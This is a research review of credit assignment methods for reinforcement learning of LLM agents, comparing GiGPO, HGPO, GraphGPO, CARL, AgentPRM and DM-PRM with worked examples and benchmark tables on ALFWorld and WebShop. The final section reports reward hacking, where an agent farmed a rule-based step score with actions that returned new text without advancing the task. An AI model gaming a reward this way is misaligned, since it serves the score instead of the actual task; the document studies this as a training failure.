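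The model still performed relatively well when the tests used a different format, so it had not forgotten how to use tools. Hao and colleagues conclude that training had made the model far too likely to produce a few markers. Training on correct examples before reinforcement learning prevented the collapse in this model, and alternating between the two kinds of training also made learning more stable. However, the models trained with the alternating method did worse on unfamiliar formats and content.

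This looks more like unstable optimisation than a failure to identify the right step. The two are hard to separate completely, because an outcome reward credits a misplaced marker in a successful attempt as much as the useful text around it.

### Too little tool use and too much

An agent that uses its tools less may have learned that it doesn't need them. *AdaTooler-V* (2025) reports that its model's training accuracy rose from about 60% to 70% while unnecessary tool use fell rapidly. Many of the images were simple enough that the model could answer without tools.

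Kim and colleagues tested this more carefully with an agent that could zoom in on parts of a picture to answer questions about object positions. During training, the share of attempts that used the tool fell from about 20% to 2%, while accuracy rose to 59.2%. A model trained and tested without the tool reached 58.1%. Kim and colleagues infer that using the tool early on helped the model learn to do without it, but confirming such a small difference would require repeated training runs.

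Tool use fell even though the training method gave each token equal weight and excluded attempts that ran out of turns instead of counting them as failures. A penalty for long attempts therefore does not fully explain the decline.

Directly rewarding tool use led to the opposite problem. Agents called the tool constantly, but their accuracy improved only slightly. Their attempts also became more alike, as they had in ordinary training. Encouraging varied attempts produced the best results, even though tool use again declined. For this agent, the variety of its attempts seems to have mattered more than how often it zoomed in.

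Training can also make an agent better at ignoring a tool than at using it. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) found that training mostly reduced the harm that a zoom tool did on questions the model could already answer, and did less to help the model correct its mistakes. The trained model got 370 questions wrong both with and without access to the tool, and on 271 of them it had not called the tool when it was available. Avoiding the tool may have hurt the model on these questions, but we would have to make it zoom in on the right place to know whether the tool could have helped.

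### What a fair comparison requires

Agents fail to learn for several reasons, so showing the benefit of better step credit requires keeping everything else the same. Zhang's list of what to keep the same includes the base model, data, optimiser, number of trajectories, task version and grader. Results copied from other papers rarely meet this standard. Fan and colleagues ran GRPO themselves but took their PPO result on ALFWorld from another paper, so PPO's lower score (54.4% against 66.3% for GRPO) is weak evidence that training a value function hurts performance.

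The comparison also has to count all the computation. Suppose a method estimates the credit of ten steps by finishing the task five times from each. These 50 partial runs take about as much computation as 25 complete ones, so the method should be compared with GRPO given 25 extra attempts. A reported saving may also cover only part of the computation. Zhang points out that CARL, a method that trains only on selected actions, matched its baseline with 72% fewer gradient updates, but this does not mean it needed 72% fewer attempts.

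Researchers need to train with several random seeds because one run may collapse and another may not. Testing one trained model several times shows only how much that model's results vary. Researchers should also decide in advance at what point in training to measure success. If they report each method's best result during training, as the main comparison in *RAGEN-2* does, the scores will not reflect a later collapse.

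Zhang checked how well 42 papers on credit assignment for LLMs met such standards.

| What the paper reports | Papers out of 42 |
|---|---|
| A comparison with a method that gives credit to whole trajectories | 40 |
| A test that removes the new credit method | 39 |
| The same model, data and budget for both methods | 19 fully, 21 partly |
| A figure for the extra cost of the credit method | 21, plus 2 with an indirect measure |
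| Repeated training runs | 10 |
| Repeated tests of a trained model, but not repeated training | 7 |
| No measure of uncertainty | 21 |

Nearly all the papers include a baseline, but fewer than half fully match the conditions and fewer than a quarter repeat the training. Repeated training is more common in papers on agents or multi-agent systems (9 of 27) than in those on reasoning (1 of 15). The 42 papers are not a random sample, so these shares may not hold for the whole field. A method's reported advantage is harder to trust when one of these items is missing, though the method may still work.

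Even the results of a well-matched comparison may not apply to larger models. *The Horizon Gap* describes a study in which small models benefited from rewards that changed in stages, while larger ones learned faster with a simpler scheme. Most of the experiments above used models with 7 billion parameters or fewer.

It also remains unclear whether a developer with a fixed amount of computation should sample more trajectories with crude credit or fewer with precise credit. Zhang found no paper that systematically compares the two, but guesses that more trajectories may work better for short tasks and more precise credit for long ones.

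## Training with credit from comparing trajectories

Several attempts at one task often reach the same situation, such as the same page of search results. If the agent acts differently there and the attempts end differently, comparing them gives information about that step, not just about each attempt as a whole. Methods built on this idea don't need step labels or a learned value function.

### Grouping steps by state

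Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, introduced GiGPO, which makes these comparisons without running any extra attempts.

1. Run the agent several times (eight in their experiments) on one task from the same starting point. Calculate each trajectory's advantage as in GRPO, and call it Aᴱ.
2. Find the states that occur more than once, whether in different trajectories or at different times in the same one. In WebShop, a state is the page in front of the agent.
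3. For each of these states, collect every action the agent took there, along with its discounted return.
4. Compare each return with the others in the group. This gives the step advantage, Aˢ.
5. Add the two advantages together.

The discounted return of a step at time t is

Rₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + … + γᵀ⁻ᵗr_T

where r is the reward at each step, T is the last step and γ is a number between 0 and 1. If the only reward is a 1 at the end, a success n steps away counts as γⁿ, so quicker routes to success get more credit. The step advantage and the total are

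Aˢ = (Rₜ − mean of the group's returns) / (standard deviation of the group's returns)

A = Aᴱ + ωAˢ

Feng and colleagues set the weight ω to 1. They also tested a version that skips the division by the standard deviation.

Suppose an agent has to buy a particular shirt, and three trajectories reach the same results page. In the first, the agent opens the right shirt, selects the size and buys it. In the second, it opens the wrong shirt, returns to the results, and then takes the same steps as in the first. In the third, it goes to the next page and never finds the shirt. With γ = 0.9, the actions on the results page get the following credit, calculated before rounding.

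| Trajectory | Action on the results page | Return | Aˢ | Aᴱ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open the right shirt | 0.81 | +0.72 | +0.71 | +1.43 |
| 2, first visit | Open the wrong shirt | 0.66 | +0.26 | +0.71 | +0.97 |
| 2, second visit | Open the right shirt | 0.81 | +0.72 | +0.71 | +1.43 |
| 3 | Go to the next page | 0 | −1.70 | −1.41 | −3.12 |

GRPO would give the first three actions the same credit, while GiGPO gives opening the right shirt more credit than opening the wrong one. But opening the wrong shirt still gets positive credit, because the agent recovered. The return also depends on everything the agent does afterwards. If the agent opened the right shirt on a fourth attempt but then bought the wrong size, the return would be 0, and GiGPO would penalise opening the right shirt as heavily as going to the next page.

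When Feng and colleagues trained a model in ALFWorld, more than 65% of the distinct states in a group of trajectories appeared at least twice. Early in training, states recurred partly because the agent moved in loops, and over 20% of them were visited at least ten times. Later, most states were visited six to eight times, or about once per trajectory. Finding and comparing the states took about half a second of a six-minute training iteration. If no state recurs, the step advantage is zero and GiGPO becomes GRPO.

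### The same state with a different history

Two trajectories can reach the same state in different ways. Opening a fridge makes sense if the agent hasn't looked inside yet, but not if the agent has just closed it. The prompt usually includes the last few steps, so the agent can tell these situations apart, but GiGPO puts them in one group.

One fix is to compare only steps with the same state and the same recent history, but He, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchy-of-Groups Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, found that this leaves too few steps and that training on these exact matches alone failed. About 97% of steps in ALFWorld shared their current state with another step, but only 19% also shared the four states before it. In WebShop the share fell from about 90% to 9%.

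Their method, HGPO, uses several groups for each step. One contains all steps with the same current state, the next only those that also share the previous state, and so on up to K previous states. HGPO calculates an advantage Aₖ within each group and takes a weighted average:

Aᴴ = Σ wₖAₖ, with wₖ = (k + 1) / (1 + 2 + … + (K + 1))

For K = 2, the weights are 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, so the closest matches count most. HGPO includes the large groups because an average over two or three steps is very noisy. It leaves out the trajectory advantage.

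With a 1.5-billion-parameter model that was given its last two steps, HGPO scored 92.8% on ALFWorld and 71.5% on WebShop, while GiGPO scored 90.2% and 66.5%. Giving the model four steps instead of two raised GiGPO's scores to 93.3% and 73.2%, a larger gain than switching to HGPO. Some of the difficulty may therefore come from what the agent remembers rather than how training divides the credit. With a 7-billion-parameter model, HGPO's average gain over GiGPO was below one percentage point.

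The WebShop results give little support to the explanation based on history. With K = 2, all three variants that He and colleagues tested did better than the full HGPO method: one without the history groups (73.2%), one with equal weights (74.0%) and one with the trajectory advantage added back (76.8%). These differences may be noise, since the standard deviations were as large as four points and mostly came from repeated tests of a trained model. On ALFWorld, however, removing the history groups lowered success by 1.9 points in familiar rooms and 5.0 points in new ones.

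### Distance to the goal

GiGPO and HGPO still credit a step based on how its own trajectory ended. In *Beyond Trajectory-Level Attribution*, Cheng, He and colleagues (2026) counted how often this misassigns credit early in training on ALFWorld. About 22% of the steps in failed trajectories brought the agent closer to the goal, while about 65% of the steps in successful ones did not.

Their method, GraphGPO, merges all attempts at a task into one graph, in which each distinct state is a point and each step is an arrow from one state to the next. It then finds d(s), the smallest number of steps from state s to success. The route can combine parts of several trajectories, even if the agent never followed it from start to finish. A step that leads to state s′ earns

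Rᴳ = ω^(d(s′) + 1)

where ω is now a discount between 0 and 1. If there is no route from s′ to success, GraphGPO treats s′ as one step farther away than the farthest state that has one. It compares the values of all the steps that leave the same state, as GiGPO does with returns, and adds the trajectory advantage.

In the shirt example with ω = 0.9, opening the right shirt leaves two steps to success and gets 0.73. Opening the wrong shirt leaves four, since the agent has to go back first, and gets 0.59. The next page has no known route to success and gets 0.53. If each kind of step counts once, the step advantages are +1.35, −0.32 and −1.03, so opening the wrong shirt now has a negative step advantage.

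The attempt that opened the right shirt but bought the wrong size also gets fairer credit. Opening the shirt earns the same +1.35 as in the successful attempts, and the step that chose the wrong size gets the low value. Cheng and colleagues describe a similar case, in which the graph shows which action caused a failure because no path from that action leads to success.

However, "no route" only means that none of the attempts found one. If the next page listed the same shirt at the top but the agent overlooked it, GraphGPO would still assign the blame to the decision to turn the page. The distance also doesn't account for how reliably the agent can follow a route, so one lucky success makes every state along the way look close to the goal. GraphGPO's formal guarantees assume that an action in a given state always has the same result.

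With few attempts, the graph also has large gaps. Gan (2026) points out in *TIGPO* that an early attempt may discover the first half of a solution and a later attempt the second half, but GraphGPO discards its graph after each update. TIGPO keeps a graph for each task and returns to old tasks after a delay. It uses the old steps only to measure distances and trains only on new attempts. It still cannot measure distances if the graph contains no successful attempt.

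### Success rates on ALFWorld and WebShop

In December 2026, Fan and colleagues published a comparison of these methods using Qwen2.5-1.5B. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

| Method | ALFWorld, familiar rooms | ALFWorld, new rooms | WebShop | Origin of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 66.3 | 63.7 | 59.1 | Fan and colleagues' own runs |
| GiGPO | 86.3 | 86.6 | 66.1 | Fan and colleagues' own runs |
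| HGPO | 92.8 | 90.2 | 71.5 | Copied from He and colleagues, K = 2 |
| GraphGPO | 88.6 | 88.3 | 73.8 | Fan and colleagues' own runs |

In this table, HGPO appears to lead GiGPO by 6.5 points on ALFWorld, but the lead was only 2.6 points when He and colleagues ran both methods. We also can't tell whether HGPO is better than GraphGPO on ALFWorld, because different teams ran them.

A single method's results vary widely between papers. GRPO scored 66.3% on ALFWorld and 59.1% on WebShop in this comparison, 72.8% and 56.8% in the tests by Feng and colleagues, and 77.9% and 71.4% in those by Cheng and colleagues. All three teams used the same base model and groups of eight attempts. The spread is larger than the differences between GiGPO, HGPO and GraphGPO in the table, so a fair comparison requires running every method under the same conditions.

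GiGPO's advantage over GRPO is better supported. In the three papers that ran both, GiGPO scored 13 to 20 points higher on ALFWorld and 2 to 11 points higher on WebShop. GraphGPO beat GiGPO in both papers that compared them, by about 2 points on ALFWorld and by 5 and 8 points on WebShop.

Choosing better attempts to learn from can matter as much as dividing the credit better. When Cheng and colleagues replaced groups in which all attempts succeeded or all failed, GiGPO improved from 90.9% to 96.4% on ALFWorld and from 73.8% to 81.3% on WebShop. These gains were larger than those from switching to GraphGPO, but the resampling required extra attempts. Fan and colleagues improved GRPO, GiGPO and GraphGPO by adding a separate score for each step. They compared their method only with peer-reviewed ones, which left out newer work such as GraphHCA, a hindsight credit assignment method from September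 2026.

### Sampling branches from one step

GiGPO relies on trajectories reaching the same state by chance. An alternative is to create a shared state deliberately by stopping at an intermediate step and sampling several continuations from there.

VinePPO, first published in 2024, did this for mathematical reasoning. As *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains, it takes advantage of the fact that one can feed any partial answer back to the model and let it continue. VinePPO estimates the value of a partial answer as the average reward of its continuations, which replaces PPO's learned value function. The credit of a step is the change in value:

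A = V(after the step) − V(before the step)

If two of eight continuations succeed from before a step and six of eight succeed from after it, the step gets a credit of +0.5. With so few continuations, the standard error of that credit is about 0.2.

For an agent, the training program also has to restore the environment. This is easier for search agents because they mostly read documents and change nothing. *TreePS-RAG* (2026) samples a tree of steps for such agents and values each step by the average outcome of the attempts that continue from it.

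Wang, Zheng and Xu (2026) observed in *RTMC* that ordinary attempts already form a tree where they overlap. Like GiGPO, RTMC groups attempts by state, but it averages the returns of identical actions at each state to estimate Q(s, a), then subtracts V(s) to get the advantage.

If the agent took the same action twice and only one attempt succeeded, GiGPO rewards one instance and penalises the other, while RTMC gives both the same credit. *Back to the Definition* (2026) argues that this makes no essential difference. This holds for the total credit for an action, because GiGPO's returns add up to the same total as RTMC's before GiGPO divides by the standard deviation. RTMC's averaging could still reduce noise when the model writes different reasoning before the same action.

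Actual branching provides stronger evidence than chance overlaps, because reruns from a restored state rank above comparisons of logged runs in Zhang's tiers.

Branches do cost extra computation. A branch that starts at a random point takes about half as much as a complete attempt, according to *Tree-Aware Posterior Distillation for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026). A tree with M complete attempts and N branches from each therefore costs as much as G complete attempts if

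M(1 + N/2) ≈ G

Running two complete attempts with six branches each takes about as much compute as GRPO's usual eight attempts. This produces 14 outcomes instead of eight, but from only two independent beginnings, so the agent may never try a different plan.

Other methods save computation by branching only at promising points. *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a judge compare trajectories and pick one segment that may have been decisive, then samples continuations from the start and end of that segment. *Hindsight Credit Assignment over Trees for Agentic RL* (2026) looks for states that also occur in a successful attempt. If the agent is about to act differently there, a second branch takes the action from the successful attempt and then continues freely. This resembles replay for diagnosis, with the branch that keeps the agent's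 own action as the control.

### Training only on steps that matter

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CARL*, measured how many steps affect the outcome for agents that answer questions by searching for documents and reading them. At 294 states from 70 tasks, the researchers sampled different actions and then let the agent continue with its most likely choices. At more than half of the states, the choice of action had almost no effect on the reward. At about 10% of them, the standard deviation of the reward was above 0.4. This is a rough estimate, for one kind of agent, of decision density, the share of critical steps in Pernot and Retault's theory.

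Choosing what to search for or which page to open mattered more than reading the results or writing the answer. The first few steps generally mattered more than later ones.

Measuring every state this way would take too long during training, so CARL uses the agent's uncertainty as a substitute. It samples several actions and calculates their entropy, which is high when the agent is about equally likely to choose any of many actions. Critical states tended to have higher entropy, but in a random pair of one critical and one non-critical state, the critical one had the higher entropy only about 71% of the time.

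CARL then proceeds as follows.

1. Run a few complete attempts.
2. Branch from the state with the fewest sampled actions relative to its entropy, and repeat until there are enough outcomes.
3. Working back from the outcomes, estimate the value of each state as the average value of the states that follow it. An action's credit is the value after it minus the value before it.
4. Train only on actions from states where the tree branched.

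The table shows average accuracy on seven question sets, as graded by an LLM, and the average number of actions per question. CARL-Lite starts from one complete attempt and CARL from eight.

| Model and action limit | Method | Accuracy | Actions sampled | Actions trained on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, 10 actions | GRPO | 59.5% | 80.9 | 80.9 |
| 4B, 10 actions | CARL-Lite | 59.6% | 39.8 | 30.5 |
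| 4B, 10 actions | CARL | 60.5% | 81.8 | 32.0 |
| 4B, 32 actions | GRPO | 59.7% | 115.2 | 115.2 |
| 4B, 32 actions | CARL | 61.9% | 141.3 | 32.0 |
| 7B, 32 actions | GRPO | 48.3% | 55.3 | 55.3 |
| 7B, 32 actions | CARL | 50.5% | 82.3 | 31.2 |

CARL's 72% reduction in updates was measured on the 4B model with a limit of 32 actions, where it sampled 23% more actions than GRPO. Sampling is often slower than updating the model. In the GraphGPO experiments, sampling took 217 seconds per iteration and updating took 74. With that ratio, the extra sampling would cancel nearly all the time saved on updates. The evidence for efficiency is stronger for CARL-Lite, which roughly halved the sampling and matched GRPO's accuracy.

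CARL's gains of one or two points are much smaller than GiGPO's on ALFWorld. The search tasks may offer less to gain, as they took about five actions on average, while ALFWorld allows 50. Step credit still mattered within CARL. Keeping the branching but giving each action the outcome reward reduced accuracy from 60.5% to 55.0%, worse than GRPO. Branching at random states instead of uncertain ones gave 58.1%.

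Entropy can't reveal a mistake that the agent makes with confidence. GPT-4.1's habit of loading every weld before reading any may be one example. An agent with such a habit has low entropy at that step, so CARL would rarely branch there, and most branches would repeat the mistake anyway.

### Separating a bad plan from a bad call

The deposit task shows what these comparisons require to separate a plan error from an order error. All four trajectories start in the same state. A and C choose the compound formula, A and B load the account before reading the rate, and only A succeeds. The table uses RTMC's averages without discounting to show the credit for the second choice when the method matches states by tools alone and when it also requires the same formula.

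| Trajectory | Choice of formula | Load or read first, same tool state | Load or read first, same tool state and formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.50 |
| B | −0.25 | +0.25 | 0 |
| C | +0.25 | −0.25 | −0.50 |
| D | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |

The last column matches the value function exactly, so B gets no credit for loading the account first and D gets no blame for its order error. The looser match gives B credit and D blame, which would be more useful for teaching the agent the right order regardless of the formula. Ignoring the history can help here because the same order is right for both formulas. If simple interest required a different tool, the looser match would mix calls that should not be compared.

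This example depends on the attempts differing in both formula and call order. If all of them had chosen simple interest, comparing them would have given no evidence that the plan was wrong. If only A had chosen compound interest, its success could not have shown whether the order of its calls mattered for that formula. The method also has to recognise when two attempts are in the same state, and what the agent can see may not be enough to tell, as with the hidden account in C.

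ALFWorld and WebShop make matching steps easy because the agent keeps returning to the same rooms and pages. In open-ended work, one agent may write "use compound interest" and another "apply yearly compounding", so an exact match would treat the same plan as two different ones. Once the plan is part of the history, later steps no longer match either, so GiGPO has few steps to compare.

Feng and colleagues suggest matching states by similarity instead. *SCAD* (2026) does this for plans by grouping subtasks whose descriptions have similar embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning). It then compares the outcomes of different subtasks that follow the same history. However, a correct subtask and a wrong one can differ by only a word, as with "calculate the simple interest" and "calculate the compound interest". A method that puts these two in one group can no longer find the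 plan error.

*MetaAgent-X* (2026) avoids the need for matching. One model writes several designs for a team of agents, and another carries out each design several times. A design's reward is the average outcome of its runs, so one badly executed run affects the plan's credit less. In the deposit task, the compound plan would succeed in about half of its runs and the simple-interest plan in none. With four runs per plan, the compound plan would still have a 1 in 16 chance of failing every time and scoring no better than the simple-interest plan. More runs reduce that risk, but a good plan will still score low if the agent can't carry it out.

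## Training with a score for each step

Comparing trajectories gives little information about a step when no state recurs, and none when every attempt fails. Scoring each step can help in both cases because it evaluates the step directly. The scores can come from a model, called a process reward model, from hand-written rules, or from the agent's own probabilities. Whatever the source, the agent learns to get high scores, which may not be the same as completing the task.

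### Rules for tool calls

Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure*, began with an agent that takes exactly two turns: it searches Wikipedia and then answers a question. The search turn earns a small reward if the call runs and a larger one if the results contain the answer. The method compares the attempts in a group twice, once by their search rewards (Aᴵ) and once by their final answers (Aᴼ), and gives the turns these advantages:

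search turn: Aᴵ + αAᴼ

answer turn: Aᴼ

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the final answer counts towards the search.

| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 4.7% |
| GRPO, outcome reward only | 0% |
| GRPO, search and outcome rewards added into one | 33.5% |
| Separate advantages for the two turns | 50.1% |

The agent trained only on outcomes ended up making no successful tool calls, so its 0% reflects a collapse in training. Comparing the last two rows is fairer, since both methods reward the search as well as the answer.

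This method doesn't scale to long tasks. It samples a group of actions at every turn except the last, so a five-turn task with groups of eight would need 8⁴ = 4,096 trajectories. For longer searches, Wei and colleagues switched to PPO, whose value function can use a reward at any turn. An LLM judge that knew the correct answer scored each turn by a fixed list of rules. PPO with these per-turn scores averaged 44.7% accuracy on seven question sets, compared with 43.2% for PPO with outcome rewards. That is a gain of 1.5 percentage points (the paper's figure of about 3.5% is relative). The share of correctly formatted outputs rose more, from 89.5% to 99.9%.

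Step rewards also raised success on Sokoban puzzles to 65.6%, from 50.8% when the agent received the same kinds of reward as one sum at the end. But each puzzle had a single box, so the agent earned the reward for placing a box only when it solved the puzzle. Before that, it received only a reward for format and a small penalty for each unfinished step, so the improvement can't have come from scores for partial progress.

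### Models trained to predict success

Rules work best where a good step has a recognisable form. Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *AgentPRM*, point out that many agent steps are neither correct nor incorrect. A poor click on a website may do no harm if the agent can go back, while opening a login page leads away from the page where it wants to comment but is necessary. They therefore train a model to estimate Q(s, a), the chance of success after each action, and call this the step's promise. Progress is the change in promise from one step to the next:

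progress at step t = Q(sₜ, aₜ) − Q(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

If the environment responds predictably, this equals the advantage. The training loss is

L = L_Q + βL_A

where L_Q measures errors in promise, L_A measures errors in progress and β sets their balance. A model with perfect estimates of promise would also get progress right, so L_A adds no new information. It matters because real estimates have errors, and L_A penalises those that distort the difference between neighbouring steps.

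The labels come from outcomes rather than human judgements of steps. One older method runs the agent 16 times from each step and labels the step 1 if any run succeeds. This is generous, since a step from which each run has a 5% chance of success would get a 1 more than half the time. AgentPRM instead works backwards through complete trajectories, combining the final reward with the model's current estimates for the steps in between. On WebShop, it used about half as many sampled tokens as the older method and gave better results.

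Xi and colleagues mainly tested the scores by using them to guide an agent that was already trained. At each step, a search tried several actions and kept the ones with the highest scores. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-3B when the search kept eight candidates and tried eight actions from each. The figures are success rates, except for BabyAI, where they are average rewards.

| Source of the scores | WebShop | BabyAI (grid world) | TextCraft (crafting game) |
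|---|---|---|---|
| Model that predicts the final outcome | 57.0 | 83.7 | 43.3 |
| Model that gives every step its trajectory's reward | 54.5 | 89.1 | 44.3 |
| AgentPRM | 76.0 | 89.8 | 56.7 |

The team also tried reinforcement learning with PPO on two tasks, and AgentPRM improved the agent more steadily than the other reward models did.

AgentPRM's advantage may depend on the set-up. Oh and colleagues trained their own version and used it to choose among eight finished attempts at each WebShop task. Its choices succeeded on 33 of 100 tasks, while random choices would have succeeded on 31. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) describes a different method, also named AgentPRM, with which small models outperformed GPT-4o on ALFWorld.

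### Scores from the agent's own model

An agent's model assigns a probability to any text, including the correct answer and actions the agent has already taken. Several methods compute step scores from these probabilities, so they don't need a separate reward model.

Information Gain-based Policy Optimization (IGPO) is designed for search agents. It rewards a turn for making the correct answer more likely:

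rₜ = P(correct answer | history up to turn t) − P(correct answer | history up to turn t − 1)

If the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.10 before a search and 0.40 after reading the results, the search gets a reward of 0.30. This method requires a known answer, and the reward is only as reliable as the model's probabilities. A page that lists the correct answer among several wrong ones could raise that answer's probability without providing evidence for it.

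Hindsight credit, which HCAPO applies to LLM agents, asks how much more likely an action looks once we know that the attempt succeeded. By Bayes' rule,

P(a | s, success) / π(a | s) = Q(s, a) / V(s)

where π(a | s) is the agent's usual probability of choosing the action. In the deposit task, the agent chooses compound interest half the time, but every successful attempt uses it. The ratio is 1 / 0.5 = 2, so the choice doubles the chance of success from 0.25 to 0.5, as the value function also found. Wording that makes no difference has a ratio of 1 and gets no credit. The formula is exact, but the probability on the left has to be estimated. A model told that an attempt succeeded may simply find all of its actions more plausible.

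In Yin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Credit*, the agent picks out the important steps in words. When its history gets too long, it writes a summary to replace it and cites the turns that contained critical evidence. An agent could exploit this by citing everything, so the method checks each cited turn against similar turns in other attempts at the same question. It then multiplies the turn's advantage by a weight:

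Âₜ = wₜÂ

| Attempts that cite a similar turn | Weight wₜ |
|---|---|
| At least two successful, none failed | Large boost |
| Both successful and failed | 1 (no change) |
| At least two failed, none successful | Stronger penalty, reduced later in training |
| One successful, none failed | Ordinary boost |

On difficult search questions, this raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy to 47.0%, compared with 41.4% for the best competing method. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 40.6% and 32.1%. The test had only 83 questions, so the differences are about five and seven questions, respectively.

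The agent's citations alone did not help the smaller model. Without the comparison across attempts, accuracy was 28.9%, lower than the 32.1% for a method that used summaries but gave every turn equal credit. When Yin and colleagues removed only the penalties for repeated failures, the agent searched excessively and failed to commit to an answer. Even the full method can't give positive credit to a good step in a failed attempt, because the weights never change the sign of the advantage.

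### What reinforcement learning has already changed

Progress advantage, introduced by Oh and colleagues, gets its scores from a model that has already been through reinforcement learning. It compares how likely that model is to take an action with how likely an earlier version was:

A(s, a) = β log [π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)]

Here π is the trained model, π_ref is the reference model that training kept it close to, and the constant β sets how strongly it did so. The logarithm is about +1.10 if training raised the probability of a tool call from 0.2 to 0.6, and about −1.39 if training lowered it from 0.2 to 0.05.

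The formula follows from the training objective, which rewards success and penalises departures from the reference. The best possible model under that objective multiplies the reference's probability of each action by exp(A/β), and taking logarithms gives the score. In practice, training is imperfect and companies rarely release the exact reference.

Oh and colleagues could control both in small puzzle games. On Sokoban, with the true reference, the method picked a successful attempt out of 128 every time. With an older base model as the reference, it beat a random choice by only 4.1 points. On FrozenLake, where the agent can slip, the method did far worse than a perfect selector with every reference.

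On four sets of agent tasks, the team generated eight attempts per task and chose the one with the highest score. Qwen3.5-9B's average success rate was 62.1% with this method, compared with 54.7% for a random choice and 55.8% for the best competing score. These results are optimistic because the team picked the best of 25 ways to combine the scores for each set of tasks. When the team used one combination for all tasks, the method still had the best average rank.

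They also used the scores to attribute failures in the Who&When logs, naming the step with the lowest score as the decisive error. On the long logs from Magentic-One, they report accuracy close to that of AgenTracer, which was trained for failure attribution. But GPT-4o produced the steps in these logs, so a low score may mean only that another model would have phrased the action differently.

These tests used progress advantage to choose or diagnose finished attempts. Using it to train the same kind of agent would carry a further risk, because a bad habit that earlier training had reinforced, such as loading every weld before reading any, would get a positive score.

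### Asking a general decision model

Fan and colleagues published DM-PRM in December 2026. It uses an existing model, Jev 1.13, to evaluate each step by answering yes-or-no questions with probabilities. The team didn't train Jev 1.13 on step labels or adapt it to the tasks.

1. The agent makes eight attempts at a task, and GRPO or a similar method calculates the usual advantages from their outcomes.
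2. The decision model receives the task and the full log of an attempt, including whether it succeeded. For each step, it answers whether the step "made progress" towards completing the task.
3. The training program standardises the answers and adds them to the advantages.

If p is the probability that a step made progress, its credit and new advantage are

c = (p − μ) / max(σ, 0.1)

A_new = A + wc

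where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of p over all steps of the eight attempts. The weight w was 1 on ALFWorld and 0.3 on WebShop. The minimum of 0.1 prevents tiny differences between nearly identical answers from producing large credits.

The table shows success rates for Qwen2.5-1.5B after 150 training iterations.

| Training method | ALFWorld, alone | ALFWorld, with DM-PRM | WebShop, alone | WebShop, with DM-PRM |
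|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 66.3% | 90.0% | 59.1% | 72.2% |
| GiGPO | 86.3% | 91.3% | 66.1% | 69.6% |
| GraphGPO | 88.6% | 94.0% | 73.8% | 75.9% |

The gain was largest for GRPO, which does not assign credit to individual steps. In ALFWorld rooms that the agent had not seen in training, GRPO's success rate rose even more, from 63.7% to 92.9%. The agent also learned faster, reaching 80% in validation tests at iteration 70, while GiGPO needed 120 iterations and GRPO never reached 80%.

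Part of the explanation is that DM-PRM can learn from groups in which every attempt fails. In nine such ALFWorld groups, the agent went somewhere new, opened something or handled an object in only 21% of steps, but these steps made up 93% of the top tenth by credit. Scoring took less than 2% of training time and cost under $20 per run.

On ALFWorld, the kind of step explained 39% of the variation in the decision model's scores, and the outcome of the attempt explained 7%. So although the model receives the outcome as input, it mostly did not just give high scores to every step of a successful attempt.

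The title *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* overstates the paper's evidence, which comes from one small agent in two simulated environments. The questions also contain much human knowledge about the tasks. For example, the ALFWorld question lists opening an unsearched place and picking up a needed object as progress. Someone would have to write a similar description for each new environment, and progress is harder to define in open-ended software repair.

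Most WebShop test goals also occur in training. When Fan and colleagues kept the test goals out of training, DM-PRM raised GRPO's success rate from 69.2% to 77.0%, with one run of each. That 7.8-point gain is still substantial, but smaller than the 13 points in the main results.

### When browsing scores higher than buying

The first version of DM-PRM's credit taught the WebShop agent to buy less. An untrained agent usually buys the wrong product, so the decision model correctly gives most of its purchases low scores. Searches look reasonable even when nothing comes of them. These were the average scores before training:

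| Action | Average score |
|---|---|
| Return to the search page | 0.47 |
| Search | 0.46 |
| Open a product | 0.25 |
| Select an option | 0.18 |
| Buy | 0.08 |
| All steps | 0.20 |

The credit for each step was based on a comparison with the average of all steps. This made training encourage searching and discourage buying, although the agent can't succeed without a purchase. In a pilot run, purchases fell from 39 to 23 out of 128 attempts within three iterations.

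The solution was to compare each action only with others of its kind from the same type of page. Suppose σ is 0.25 and the averages in the table apply to one task. A purchase with a score of 0.15 has a credit of −0.20 when compared with all steps but +0.28 when compared with other purchases. A search with a score of 0.40 has a credit of +0.80 when compared with all steps but −0.24 when compared with other searches. The credits within each kind add up to zero, so they encourage better purchases without encouraging or discouraging purchases in general.

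ALFWorld didn't need this change because the actions that complete its tasks, such as taking and heating objects, already scored above average. Fan and colleagues recommend checking the average for each kind of action before training starts.

The drawback of this change is that the corrected credit no longer reflects whether the agent should keep searching or buy, which is itself a planning decision. The agent can learn when to stop searching only from the outcome. In the final tests, the agent trained with DM-PRM bought the wrong product about half as often as the one trained with GRPO, but it ended without a purchase somewhat more often (7.2% of attempts, compared with 4.7%).

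### How agents exploit step scores

Fan and colleagues also replaced the decision model with a simple rule that scored a step 0 if it was invalid, had no effect or repeated an earlier step with the same result, and 1 otherwise. Within eight updates, the ALFWorld agent had reduced useless actions faster than with the decision model. But it also looked around, checked its inventory and examined objects more often. These actions return new text, so they scored 1 without advancing the task.

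The agent's success rate rose at first and then fell. After 60 iterations, the agent completed 11.4% of tasks in familiar rooms, compared with 37.1% for plain GRPO and 72.1% with the decision model. Each figure comes from a single run, but the change in the agent's behaviour makes the cause fairly clear.

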